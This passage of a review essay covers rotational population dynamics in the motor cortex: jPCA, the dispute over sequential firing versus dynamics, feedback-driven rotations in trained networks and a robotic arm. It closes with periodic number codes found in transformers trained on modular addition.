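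Many of the preferred fragments were curved, and they were fairly stable between the first and second halves of a session. But they predicted individual spikes only weakly, with an average score of 0.60 across 859 recordings, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best neuron reached 0.96. Allowing each neuron a series of preferred directions reduced the error in decoding the hand's direction by more than 10 degrees, compared with one direction per neuron at a fixed delay.

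Movement fragments describe the neurons better than a single direction does, but they don't explain why a neuron's activity relates to the hand's movement 300 milliseconds later. The neuron might represent a piece of the coming movement, or it might belong to a circuit whose activity unfolds over that time and produces the movement. In the second case, the neuron's preferred fragment would be a by-product of the circuit's activity.

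### Preparation sets a starting state

Physiologists study preparation by showing a monkey the target and making it wait for a signal before reaching. Neurons in the motor cortex and the neighbouring premotor cortex are active during this delay. On the dynamical view, this activity puts the population into a suitable starting state for the coming reach. The state $\mathbf{x}$ then changes according to

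$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = f(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{u}(t)$$

where $f$ is the population's own rule and $\mathbf{u}$ is input from elsewhere. If $\mathbf{u}$ is negligible during the movement, the system is autonomous and two reaches can differ only because they started from different states.

Matthew Kaufman and colleagues proposed in 2014 that preparatory activity does not move the arm because it takes forms that cancel out at the muscles. If a muscle responds to the difference between two neurons, for instance, both can become more active without affecting it. *Cortical activity in the null space*, a commentary on this work, describes an apparent conflict with Georgopoulos's recordings, in which the population vector already pointed in the direction of the coming reach during the delay. The cancellation may therefore be incomplete, but gaze could also explain the conflict, because its direction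 affects these neurons and only Kaufman's monkeys had to keep their eyes on a central point.

### A rule that produces rotation

Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, looked for signs of such a rule in the population activity of reaching monkeys. They suspected that it would produce oscillations, as the circuits behind swimming and walking do. Their method, jPCA, approximates the rule by a matrix $M$ and restricts the matrix to rotations:

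$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = M\mathbf{x}, \qquad M^{\mathsf T} = -M$$

The second condition makes $M$ skew-symmetric, which means that the effect of one component on another is the exact opposite of the effect in the other direction. In two dimensions the rule becomes

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -\omega x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = \omega x_1$$

A positive $x_1$ makes $x_2$ increase, and a positive $x_2$ makes $x_1$ decrease. The state always moves at right angles to the line from the origin to it, so it travels in a circle at constant angular speed $\omega$.

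The next table shows two reaches under this rule at 2.5 turns per second, or a quarter of a turn every 100 milliseconds. The muscle responds only to $x_2$. A negative value means the muscle is less active than its average across reaches.

| Time | State, reach A | Muscle, reach A | State, reach B | Muscle, reach B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | (2, 0) | 0 | (−1, −1) | −1 |
| 100 ms | (0, 2) | 2 | (1, −1) | −1 |
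| 200 ms | (−2, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 300 ms | (0, −2) | −2 | (−1, 1) | 1 |

The muscle is most active at 100 milliseconds in reach A, while in reach B its activity is weaker and peaks at 250 milliseconds. Both reaches follow the same rule and rotate in the same direction, and only the starting state differs. The muscle signal only rises and falls, so we also need $x_1$, which runs a quarter of a cycle ahead, to see the rotation. The example is too simple in one respect, because the muscle's activity in reach B differs from the average before the movement begins. A real circuit would have to keep the preparatory state from affecting the muscles.

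Churchland and colleagues fitted the activity of a shoulder muscle with two such rotations, which grew and then faded. The two frequencies (2.8 and 0.3 Hz in one data set) were the same for all reaches, while the amplitudes and phases changed. This resembles a Fourier-like code with only two waves, except that the amplitudes also carry information. The fit was excellent, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. But the model had five adjustable numbers for every reach (two amplitudes, two phases and a constant), so the fit shows only that rotations could generate the muscle activity.

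### The recordings from reaching monkeys

The nine data sets came from four monkeys, and each contained 27 to 108 types of reach. Two monkeys made straight reaches at different speeds, and the other two also made curved reaches around obstacles. The team recorded 469 single neurons with individual electrodes and made another 364 recordings with implanted arrays. Some of the array recordings combined several neurons. The team averaged each neuron's activity over many repetitions of the same reach.

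Before applying jPCA, Churchland and colleagues subtracted each neuron's average response across all reaches at every moment, so that only the differences between reaches remained. They reduced these data to six principal components and calculated how the population's state changed every 10 milliseconds. They then found the skew-symmetric matrix that best predicted these changes and plotted the data in the plane where the matrix gave the fastest rotation.

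In this plane, the population state rotated in the same direction for every type of reach, including reaches in opposite directions and reaches that curved opposite ways. The plane accounted for 28% of the variance on average, and the two or three planes with rotations together accounted for 50 to 70%. The oscillation lasted about one cycle, or 1 to 1.5 cycles by another of the team's estimates. The main analysis covered only 200 milliseconds. At the speeds measured in the two monkeys that made straight reaches, the state turns by about 100 to 155 degrees in that time, less than half a cycle.

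The rotations were slightly slower during fast reaches than during slow ones, but had a larger amplitude. This is hard to explain if the neurons simply encode the hand's velocity, because their activity should then change faster when the hand moves faster. The result fits a circuit with its own fixed frequencies, in which larger rotations produce stronger muscle activity.

Because jPCA searches for rotation, Churchland and colleagues needed to show that it does not find rotation in all data. It found none after they shuffled the data in several ways. They also simulated neurons tuned to the hand's velocity and speed, and others tuned to position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Neither simulated population showed consistent rotation, and neither did recordings from the monkeys' muscles. Signals from the moving arm cannot have caused the first 150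 milliseconds or so of the rotation, because the hand was still at rest.

### Neurons that fire in sequence

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, proposed the simpler explanation that a population whose neurons peak one after another will trace a curved path. For example, two sinusoidal responses a quarter of a cycle apart trace a circle when plotted against each other, whatever causes the delay. Lebedev and colleagues reanalysed 218 of Churchland's recordings over 108 types of reach and found such a sequence, in much the same order for all reaches.

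Lebedev and colleagues then simulated 218 neurons that fired one after another, each with a random strength for each reach and no tuning to direction. With its usual settings, jPCA produced only noise from these data. Circles appeared once the researchers delayed the whole sequence in some reaches or omitted the step that subtracts the average response. No circles appeared when all the neurons fired at the same time. The researchers add that combining recordings from different monkeys would also produce rotations, although neurons in separate brains cannot form one dynamical system.

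The simulation shows that a circular plot is not enough to identify a dynamical system. It is less clear whether the simulation explains the monkeys' data. Churchland and colleagues subtracted the average response because a pattern common to all reaches could otherwise look like a rotation. To get circles despite this subtraction, Lebedev's team shifted the sequence by 50 to 150 milliseconds between groups of reaches. But Churchland's team had aligned their recordings to the start of each movement, which should remove most delays of that size.

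Lebedev and colleagues also used regression to map the recordings onto a figure of eight, and argued that a linear method with enough free parameters can produce almost any curve. The comparison is not quite fair, because jPCA uses only the six strongest components and its matrix has 15 free entries.

Three years earlier, Michaels, Dann and Scherberger had shown in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* (2016) that time lags can produce rotations after the average is subtracted. They simulated 200 neurons tuned to the hand's velocity, as Churchland's team had done, but gave each neuron its own delay. The delays had a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds, close to that in earlier recordings. The simulated population now rotated about as strongly as the real one.

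The waves in this simulation came partly from principal component analysis. When many neurons have the same response at different times, the correlation between two of them depends only on how far apart they are in the sequence. The principal components of such data are close to sinusoids even if no single neuron oscillates, so waves in the components are weak evidence that individual neurons oscillate. Sorscher's theory of grid cells uses similar mathematics, in which the correlation between two places depends only on the distance between them.

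Michaels and colleagues designed a stricter test. For each neuron separately, they shuffled which response belonged to which reach, but kept the correlations between neurons at least 95% similar to the originals. This preserves every neuron's delay but disrupts the relation between the starting state and later activity. The rotations persisted in the simulation with delays, but became much weaker in a simulation of Churchland's model and in the monkeys' recordings. Sequences with fixed delays are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

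Lebedev and colleagues reject this conclusion, arguing that such shuffles can produce data with real rotations that jPCA misses. In the simulation with delays, however, jPCA still found the rotations after the final version of the shuffle. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev, 2024), a later review of the dispute, mentions a stricter shuffling test by another group, which also supported genuine dynamical structure.

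In several data sets, their analysis identifies the rotations with travelling waves, in which activity passes through the population in a regular order. They found that a wave is enough to make the state rotate during a single reach. Whether many reaches rotate together depends mainly on how the variation between reaches compares with the variation within each one. A travelling wave is compatible with a dynamical rule, since a circuit can generate a wave through its own connections, but the order of the activity alone doesn't show what produces it.

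Rotations are also not specific to reaching. Kuzmina and colleagues list reports of rotations in the prefrontal cortex during decisions, the auditory cortex of mice, and a language area in people listening to speech. Activity in the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements, rotated when monkeys turned a pedal by hand but not during reaches.

### Grasping and sustained movements

If the motor cortex generally worked as an autonomous pattern generator, hand movements should also show rotations or some other regular dynamics. For *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020) trained monkeys to keep their arms still while a robot brought objects to their hands. The team analysed only the activity before contact, as the fingers formed a grip to fit the object. Using jPCA, they found rotations during reaching, as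 Churchland's team had, but weak or no rotations during grasping.

The population might follow a more complicated rule during grasping, so Suresh and colleagues also used methods that do not assume rotation. One was a network designed to infer the underlying dynamics and use them to clean up noisy recordings. This raised the share of joint-angle variance explained by decoding from 57% to 93% for reaching, but barely improved decoding for grasping.

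Another method measures "tangling", which is high when nearly identical population states change in very different ways. In an autonomous system, the same state always leads to the same change, so tangling is low if its dynamics are smooth. During reaching, motor cortex activity was much less tangled than arm movements. During grasping, it was at least as tangled as hand movements and about as tangled as activity in the somatosensory cortex, which responds mainly to signals from the body.

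Suresh and colleagues suggest two ways the dynamical view could still hold for grasping. Grasping may involve dynamics with far more dimensions than their recordings could resolve, or the motor cortex may receive stronger inputs during grasping, which move its activity away from the path its internal rule alone would produce. In the second case, the internal rule would still apply, but the motor cortex would not be autonomous. The type of movement seems to matter more than the body part, because earlier work had found rotations in people making reach-like movements with their fingers. Input from the body may also contribute to rotations during arm movements, since *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* describes rotations in both motor and somatosensory cortex when a load displaces a monkey's arm.

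Yin and colleagues tested autonomy in two people with paralysed hands, who controlled a cursor through electrodes in the motor cortex. They made some movements brief and others long by changing how far the cursor moved for a given level of activity. The brief movements took 0.43 seconds on average in one participant and 0.79 in the other, and the long ones took about 2 seconds in both. A computer slightly assisted the brief movements because they are otherwise hard to control.

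The population state changed rapidly at the start of each movement, then slowed by about 92% and stayed nearly constant while the cursor kept moving. During this nearly constant period, the participant's intended target could still be decoded from the activity. Short and long movements in the same direction started from similar states and diverged only later. The same happened when the cursor's sensitivity was constant and the targets were at different distances.

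In an autonomous system, different movements should come from different starting states, so Yin and colleagues conclude that the motor cortex receives inputs during sustained movements. These inputs might be visual, but they cannot be sensations from a moving limb, because the participants' hands did not move. The evidence for inputs is the later divergence, not the steady activity, which a recurrent network can maintain by itself. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that even this divergence does not rule out every nonlinear autonomous system.

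Yin's results limit the autonomous hypothesis mainly for movements lasting seconds. In short movements, the population state followed paths broadly like those seen in reaching monkeys. But the strength of rotation varied between sessions, participants and tasks, and did not consistently drop when the activity became steady. The participants also had no separate preparation delay, so the experiment could not examine the starting state as directly as the monkey studies did.

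### Similar dynamics in different animals

Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, asked whether different animals have similar population activity when they do the same task, even though their circuits differ and the recorded neurons are never the same. They compared 126 pairs of recording sessions from three monkeys that reached for eight targets. After reducing the activity in each session to ten principal components, they used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of one animal's components that best match weighted sums of the other's.

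After this alignment, neural activity in two monkeys was almost as similar as activity in two sets of trials from the same monkey in one session. A decoder trained on one monkey could also predict another's hand movements. Safaie and colleagues found this similarity even while monkeys waited to reach, when no movement could account for it. In four mice that pulled a joystick, the match was weaker, probably because their movements varied more. The match extended to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that does not connect directly to the spinal cord.

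Like regression, the alignment can stretch one animal's activity to fit the other's, so it does not test whether distances between population states match. The team did not use it to test for rotation either. But the alignment did not make all activity look alike, since activity from one monkey doing two different tasks matched less well than activity from two monkeys doing the same task.

Safaie and colleagues suggest that evolution has given members of a species similar circuits, which constrain their neural activity. To check that similar behaviour does not guarantee similar activity, they trained recurrent networks to make the same reaches while penalising activity that resembled that of ordinary networks. The penalised networks made nearly the same movements with clearly different activity. Without the penalty, networks that started from different random weights had more similar activity,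 despite having no evolutionary history. Their shared architecture, training method and task may be enough to produce much of the similarity.

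## Rotational activity in networks trained to move

Researchers can inspect every connection in a trained network, remove some and retrain the network, none of which is possible in a monkey. They have used such networks to study why the population state of the motor cortex rotates during reaches. Rotations appear in networks that generate muscle activity by themselves, as the dynamical view predicts. But they also appear in networks that cannot generate a pattern internally and depend on signals from a moving arm.

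### From preparation to muscle activity

Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues (2015), in *A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution*, trained recurrent networks to reproduce the muscle activity of two monkeys making 27 different reaches. Each network had 300 units and followed the rule

$$\tau\,\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = -\mathbf{x} + W^{\text{rec}}\mathbf{r} + W^{\text{in}}\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{b}, \qquad \mathbf{z} = W^{\text{out}}\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{c}$$

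Here $\mathbf{r}$ holds the units' firing rates, which rise with $\mathbf{x}$ up to a limit. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is the input, and $\mathbf{z}$ is the predicted activity in seven or eight muscle recordings. The vectors $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are constant.

Six of the seven inputs had constant levels that specified which reach to prepare. The seventh was a "hold" signal, the same for every reach. When all the inputs switched off, the network had to produce the whole sequence of muscle activity without further input. The team derived the six levels from the monkeys' recorded preparatory activity, so some resemblance between the networks' activity and the monkeys' before the movement was built in. The networks received no information about neural activity during the movement.

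For each monkey, the team trained one network with penalties on large weights, high firing rates and complicated dynamics, and another without them. The two networks reproduced the muscle activity equally well, but only the penalised one closely resembled the motor cortex. The table gives the results for one monkey.

| | Motor cortex | With penalties | Without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in muscle activity | – | 7% | 7% |
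| Fit of a pure rotation ($R^2$) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Rotation frequencies (Hz) | 2.1, 1.3, 0.9 | 2.4, 1.6, 0.9 | 1.3, 0.8, 0.6 |
| Average canonical correlation with motor cortex | – | 0.74 | 0.51 |

The second row shows the share of the moment-to-moment change in the population state that a pure rotation explains. The last row averages the ten best matches between weighted sums of units and weighted sums of neurons. A score of 0.51 on this measure is poor. An untrained network and two sets of simulated neurons tuned to the hand's movement all scored between 0.49 and 0.59, because any system that is steady before the movement and active during it will match the recordings to some extent.

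In a further set of penalised networks, the error in muscle activity fell quickly and then rose very slightly over the second half of training, while the similarity to the motor cortex kept increasing. So the penalties made the networks more like the brain by simplifying them late in training, after they had already learned the task. The simpler networks also tolerated noisy inputs and random changes to their connections much better, which is one reason a brain might use such a solution.

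Sussillo and colleagues compare their result to sparse coding, in which Gabor-like features appeared only with a penalty on activity. In both cases many solutions fit the task, and the penalty selects one that resembles the brain's. The need to produce muscle activity therefore explains the rotations only if the brain is also biased toward simple dynamics, in roughly the sense that the penalties define.

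Muscle activity does not rotate, and the recorded neurons matched the penalised network better than they matched the muscles, so the resemblance does not arise simply because motor cortex activity looks like muscle activity. *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies* (2022) reports a similar result for monkeys performing a cycling task at different speeds. Networks trained to generate the monkeys' muscle activity accounted for the responses of single neurons better than the muscle activity itself did. The networks' solutions also kept tangling low, which means that similar population states rarely led to very different changes.

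### Rotation around a fixed point

To find out how the penalised network produced its output, Sussillo's team looked for fixed points, the states $\mathbf{h}^*$ that the update rule $F$ leaves unchanged while the input stays at some constant value $\mathbf{x}^*$:

$$\mathbf{h}^* = F(\mathbf{h}^*, \mathbf{x}^*)$$

Near a fixed point, even a complicated network behaves almost linearly. If $A$ is the matrix of slopes of $F$ at that point, then

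$$\mathbf{h}_t \approx \mathbf{h}^* + A\,(\mathbf{h}_{t-1} - \mathbf{h}^*)$$

The matrix determines what happens to a small displacement from the fixed point. If every displacement shrinks, the fixed point is stable and the state returns to it. If some displacements grow, the state moves away. The matrix can also turn the displacement, so that the state circles the fixed point. For example, if a displacement turns by 3.6 degrees and shrinks by 2.5% every 5 milliseconds, the state rotates at 2 turns per second, and its distance from the fixed point falls to 8% of the original after one full turn. The rotation practically ends after one cycle, as it does in the monkeys.

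The penalised network had one fixed point that governed all 27 reaches. The preparatory inputs held the state far from it, at a different place for each reach. When the inputs switched off, the state moved towards the fixed point and then circled it. The direction of rotation was the same for every reach, but the amplitude and phase differed. Most displacements from the fixed point decayed quickly, and the few that lasted included at least three rotations at frequencies between about 0.5 and 2.5 Hz. The unpenalised networks instead had a very large number of approximate fixed points, where the state moves slowly without quite stopping.

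Because the team knew all the connections, it could also check jPCA against the true dynamics. The frequencies and planes that jPCA found from the activity alone closely matched those calculated from the weights. jPCA can therefore recover a rotation that a circuit really generates, but this result does not resolve Lebedev's objection that the method can also find rotations in neurons that merely fire in sequence.

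### Fixed points in different architectures

Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested whether the single fixed point was peculiar to one kind of network, using the four architectures they had used for the memory task. Three of these have learned gates that control how quickly units change. The networks received a constant input and had to produce a sine wave whose frequency depended on that input.

Across the architectures, the networks solved this task in much the same way. Each input had one fixed point in the middle of a circular path. Displacements from that point rotated at close to the required frequency and grew slightly, which kept the oscillation going. The circles for different frequencies lay in separate planes, stacked along a third dimension. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, describe similar activity in the motor cortex of monkeys making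 cyclic arm movements, where the population state follows ellipses stacked according to speed.

The detailed geometry of the population states varied with the networks' architecture and with the nonlinear function their units used. The arrangement of the fixed points did not vary systematically with either, though the rotation near the fixed point matched the required frequency slightly more closely in some networks than in others.

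Agreement was weaker in another task, in which the networks had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. All the architectures formed an approximate line of fixed points, so the state could rest at any running total. But the layout of these points depended on the units' nonlinear function. The networks without gates stored the total along one direction in the population space, while the gated networks spread it over many directions.

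These results support comparing dynamics as well as distances, but they do not show that a task determines the fixed points. Every network in the study had at least a small penalty on large weights, and Sussillo's unpenalised networks produced the same muscle activity with a much messier arrangement. The comparison also requires networks to have the same number of fixed points, and in the memory task the team discarded those that did not, which were less than 10% of the total.

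Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that, in the adding task, trained and untrained networks with the same nonlinear function could be more similar by canonical correlations than two trained networks with different functions. This makes Sussillo's value of 0.74 hard to interpret, because part of it could reflect the choice of units. The finding does not undermine Sussillo's comparison between networks with and without penalties, since those networks had the same basic architecture.

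### Rotations that pass through the arm

Sussillo's networks had no arm and, in the main experiments, no sensory feedback. During a real reach, signals about the arm's changing position return to the brain within tens of milliseconds. Kalidindi and colleagues studied this loop in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) by training networks to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. Each network had two layers of 500 units and received the arm's joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity after a 50-millisecond delay.

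In one task, a sudden load pushed the arm and the network had to bring it back. In the other, the network waited for a signal and then reached for a target 2 or 5 cm away. Some of the networks had no recurrent connections. Units in these networks have no memory, so their activity can vary over time only if their input does. These networks still learned both tasks, but the time they took to reach the target varied more than in the recurrent networks.

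The table shows how well a pure rotation fits the data, on the same scale as before. For the networks, the rows for units refer to the layer that controlled the muscles.

| Signal | Resisting a load | Reaching |
|---|---|---|
| Network with recurrent connections | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Network without recurrent connections | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Muscle activity, recurrent network | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Joint angles and velocities, recurrent network | 0.39 | 0.35 |
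| Motor cortex, monkeys | 0.41 | – |
| Somatosensory and parietal cortex, monkeys | 0.49 | 0.51 (one area) |

Removing the recurrent connections made the rotations weaker and slower but did not eliminate them. The fits were still better than those for surrogate data that had the same correlations across units, times and conditions but were otherwise random.

The rotations in these networks come from the arm's movement. A pendulum moves fastest in the middle of its swing and stops for an instant at each end, so its velocity runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of its position, and a plot of one against the other is a loop. When a load pushes the arm or the arm reaches for a target, a joint's velocity also changes before its angle does. Units that receive both signals therefore show the same looping pattern. The team tested this explanation by having the networks follow a target that moved at constant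 speed, which removes the usual lag between velocity and position. The rotational fit fell to 0.13 in the network and 0.04 in the arm's own motion.

This result seems to conflict with Churchland's simulations, in which neurons tuned to the hand's position, velocity and acceleration showed no consistent rotation. But the two teams analysed different signals, and how clearly rotation appears may depend on which movement variables are included and how the neurons combine them.

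### Where the rule is located

Kalidindi's networks without recurrent connections are not autonomous, as an internal pattern generator would be. If $\mathbf{s}$ is the state of the arm and $\Delta$ the feedback delay, we can write the loop as

$$\mathbf{r}(t) = g\big(\mathbf{s}(t-\Delta)\big), \qquad \frac{d\mathbf{s}}{dt} = k(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{r})$$

The units drive the arm and receive feedback from it. The arm has momentum, so its state carries over from one moment to the next and provides the memory that the units lack. If a researcher records only $\mathbf{r}$, the current activity will predict the next change fairly well, and jPCA will show a rotation. The rotation is real, but the whole loop through the body produces it. The same recordings are therefore compatible with a pattern generator in the motor cortex, feedback from the limb, or a mixture of the two.

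The recordings from monkeys fit the feedback account, since activity in areas that process signals from the body rotated at least as clearly as activity in the motor cortex. Almani and colleagues note, however, that the somatosensory and motor areas are strongly connected in both directions, so the rotations could also originate in the motor cortex and spread from there.

Timing is the main argument against feedback as the whole explanation. Movement-related activity begins about 150 milliseconds before the hand moves, and signals from the limb then need at least another 25 milliseconds to influence the cortex. Sussillo and colleagues estimate that feedback has no effect on roughly the first 200 milliseconds of this activity, which is as long as the whole period in Churchland's main analysis. Kalidindi and colleagues accept that their model doesn't capture this early activity, and that inputs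 from other brain areas or internal processing must produce it. They think feedback matters mostly once the arm is moving. In their commentary, *Sensory feedback can give rise to neural rotations*, Sani and Shanechi (2021) write only that the rotations may rely on feedback.

*Extrinsic and intrinsic dynamics in movement intermittency* (2019) offers an intermediate explanation, based on tracking tasks in which the muscles produced force without moving the limb. Changing the feedback delay altered the timing of small corrective movements but not the rotations. The paper attributes the rotations to an internal estimate of the current state, which the brain keeps updating from noisy signals to correct errors. On this account, the rotations arise inside the brain but serve feedback control rather than playing out a finished plan.

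The strength of rotation in a model also depends on design choices such as the starting weights. Kalidindi's team trained some networks with feedback about the position of the hand instead of the joints. The fit in the load task was only 0.2 with small starting weights, but 0.5 with larger ones. Larger starting weights encourage strong internal activity, and modellers often use them for networks that have to work without feedback.

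### A robotic arm with artificial muscles

*Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated arm with a physical one. The arm's twelve artificial muscles are made of fibres that contract when an electric current heats them. The fibres' electrical resistance changes with their length, so each muscle also works as a length sensor. Other sensors measure the joint angles, and cameras track the tip of the arm.

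The controller has a recurrent layer of 512 LSTM units and sets the current in each muscle. It learned in simulation by reinforcement learning, without being given the correct muscle activity. It was rewarded for bringing the tip close to a target with little current, with a bonus for coming within 2 mm. It then controlled the physical arm without further training, with an average error below 5 mm.

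Chen and colleagues trained controllers with different combinations of camera, joint and muscle-length feedback, and found rotations in the recurrent layer with every combination. The input layer and the muscle commands did not rotate. The team fitted the rotations in 30 dimensions, so the fitted matrix had 435 free entries instead of the 15 in Churchland's analysis, which makes a good fit easier to get. But the fits were still clearly better than fits to surrogate data with the same number of free entries.

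A feedforward controller showed weaker and less regular rotations. This agrees with Kalidindi's finding that recurrent connections strengthen rotations but are not necessary for them. However, this controller was also less accurate, so its arm moved differently and sent back different signals, which could explain part of the change.

The team then varied the number of independent signals, or channels, that controlled the muscles. The arm's tip can move in three dimensions, so with three channels the controller has only one way to make each movement. With 6 and then 12 channels, the rotations became more regular and the arm more accurate.

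Chen and colleagues conclude that rotation steers the arm by producing corrections at right angles to the reach. They set the recurrent layer to a constant pattern along the first axis of the plane with the strongest rotation. With 6 or 12 channels, the arm tended to move at about 90 degrees to the reach, but with three channels the angle was often quite different. They also found that the rotating part of the activity carried little information about the direction of the target. Cutting the connections of the units that contributed most to the rotation increased the error more than cutting those of random units.

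These tests leave the steering claim uncertain. A constant pattern does not rotate, so the first test shows the effect of pushing the state along one axis, not of turning it. Angles near 90 degrees are also the most likely by chance. In three-dimensional space, half of all directions lie within 30 degrees of perpendicular to any given line. The difference between three channels and twelve suggests that chance is not the full explanation, but the size of the effect is hard to judge without a chance baseline. Cutting a unit's connections also removes any contribution it makes that is unrelated to rotation.

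The evidence from animals is weaker still. The team fitted a linear map from the activity of 141 neurons in a monkey's motor cortex to the path of its hand, then passed only the rotating component of that activity through the map. The output swung from side to side across the path, but an oscillating signal will oscillate after any linear map. Nobody altered the monkey's neural activity to see whether its hand would change course.

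The robot's movements are not ballistic either. The plots of its rotations cover about 10 seconds, while a monkey's reach takes a few hundred milliseconds. Every controller received feedback throughout, so the study cannot show whether the rotations would continue without it, which is the disputed question for fast reaches.

### Shared dynamics without a known circuit

These networks match the motor cortex most closely in the activity of the whole population. In both Sussillo's penalised network and the monkeys' neurons, activity went from a steady preparatory state to a rotation that soon faded. The rotations had similar frequencies and went in one direction for all reaches. This similarity is more in dynamics than in geometry, and canonical correlation does not test dynamics.

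The units' tuning curves match those of neurons only loosely. The activity of some units in the penalised network plateaued before the movement and peaked several times during it, as it does in many neurons. Each unit's response was an almost random mixture of the same few rotations, so there is no reason to expect a particular unit to correspond to a particular neuron.

It remains unclear whether the motor cortex generates the rotation itself or a feedback loop through the arm sustains it. The fixed point in Sussillo's network follows from connections that the team could inspect, but its counterpart in the monkeys is inferred from recorded activity, and Kalidindi's networks show that similar activity can arise without recurrent connections. Recordings of normal reaches cannot easily separate the two explanations, because the brain's commands and the arm's movement change together. Blocking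 or altering the signals from the limb partway through a fast reach would be more informative. The rotation should continue largely unchanged if the motor cortex generates it, but should change soon after the feedback does if the loop through the arm sustains it.

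## Periodic codes for numbers in transformers

Arithmetic in transformers is a better test of whether networks find periodic codes by themselves than the cases so far. The researchers who discovered these codes had no brain recording to imitate and had not built waves into the number code. In most of the earlier cases, physiologists had described the pattern in the brain before anyone looked for it in a network. Some of those networks also included design choices that favour the pattern, such as the place-cell targets that help to produce grid cells.

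A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. It starts with a learned list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, and each layer changes these lists in two steps. First, attention passes information between tokens as a weighted sum, with weights that depend on what the tokens contain. Then a small feedforward network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the transformer calculates a score for every possible next token, and the token with the highest score is its best guess.

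### Adding angles on a clock

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number $P$, which is 12 on an ordinary clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. To add 8 and 7, we add these angles and get 450 degrees, or one full turn plus 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock. A grid module updates its phase in the same way when an animal moves.

The transformers in question store an angle as two coordinates, its cosine and its sine. Adding the coordinates of two angles does not add the angles. That requires products, as in the identities

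$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

where $w = 2\pi k/P$ and the whole number $k$ sets the frequency. On the clock, 8 has a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87, and 7 has the same two values the other way round. The identities give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, the coordinates of 3 o'clock.

The network also has to turn this position into a score for each possible answer $c$. It can do so with a weighted sum of cosines,

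$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of wave $k$. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. With one wave on the 12-hour clock, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9 scores −1.

When $P$ is 113, a single wave can give a wrong answer almost the same score as the correct one. A wave with $k = 14$ repeats about every 8 numbers, so an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. If we add waves with $k$ = 35, 41, 42 and 52 at equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores only 1.4.

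### Removing waves from a trained network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found these five frequencies in a one-layer transformer they had trained on addition modulo 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did poorly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

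A Fourier transform of the embeddings showed six strong frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of them. The weights from the 512 MLP units to the output consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The activity feeding into these patterns closely followed the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$. The scoring rule above explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Most MLP units specialised in a single frequency.

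To test whether the network depends on the waves, which a good fit alone does not show, the team altered the network and measured its loss. Loss measures error and is 0 for perfect predictions and 4.73 for assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 MLP units with formulas that each use one frequency | 0.00000025 |
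| Keep only the ten wave patterns in the MLP's activity | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten wave patterns from the MLP's activity | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. This is stronger evidence for a mechanism than physiologists have for any of the codes recorded in brains, because the team could remove a single frequency without changing anything else.

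The waves developed gradually. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. It then built up the wave-based solution over about 8,000 passes, while its performance on new pairs hardly changed. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only in the last phase, when the network lost the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute both later phases to weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all the weights. It favours the waves because they need smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks did not generalise on this task. Nobody built in the waves, but the training included a general preference for simple solutions, as it did in sparse coding and in Sussillo's motor networks.

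### The clock and the pizza

Other networks use a circle of numbers without adding angles on it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. The first kind had ordinary attention and used the method above, which they call the clock algorithm. Ordinary attention can multiply because it scales the tokens' contents by weights that also depend on the tokens. The second kind had fixed attention weights, so it added the two embeddings before any nonlinear step.

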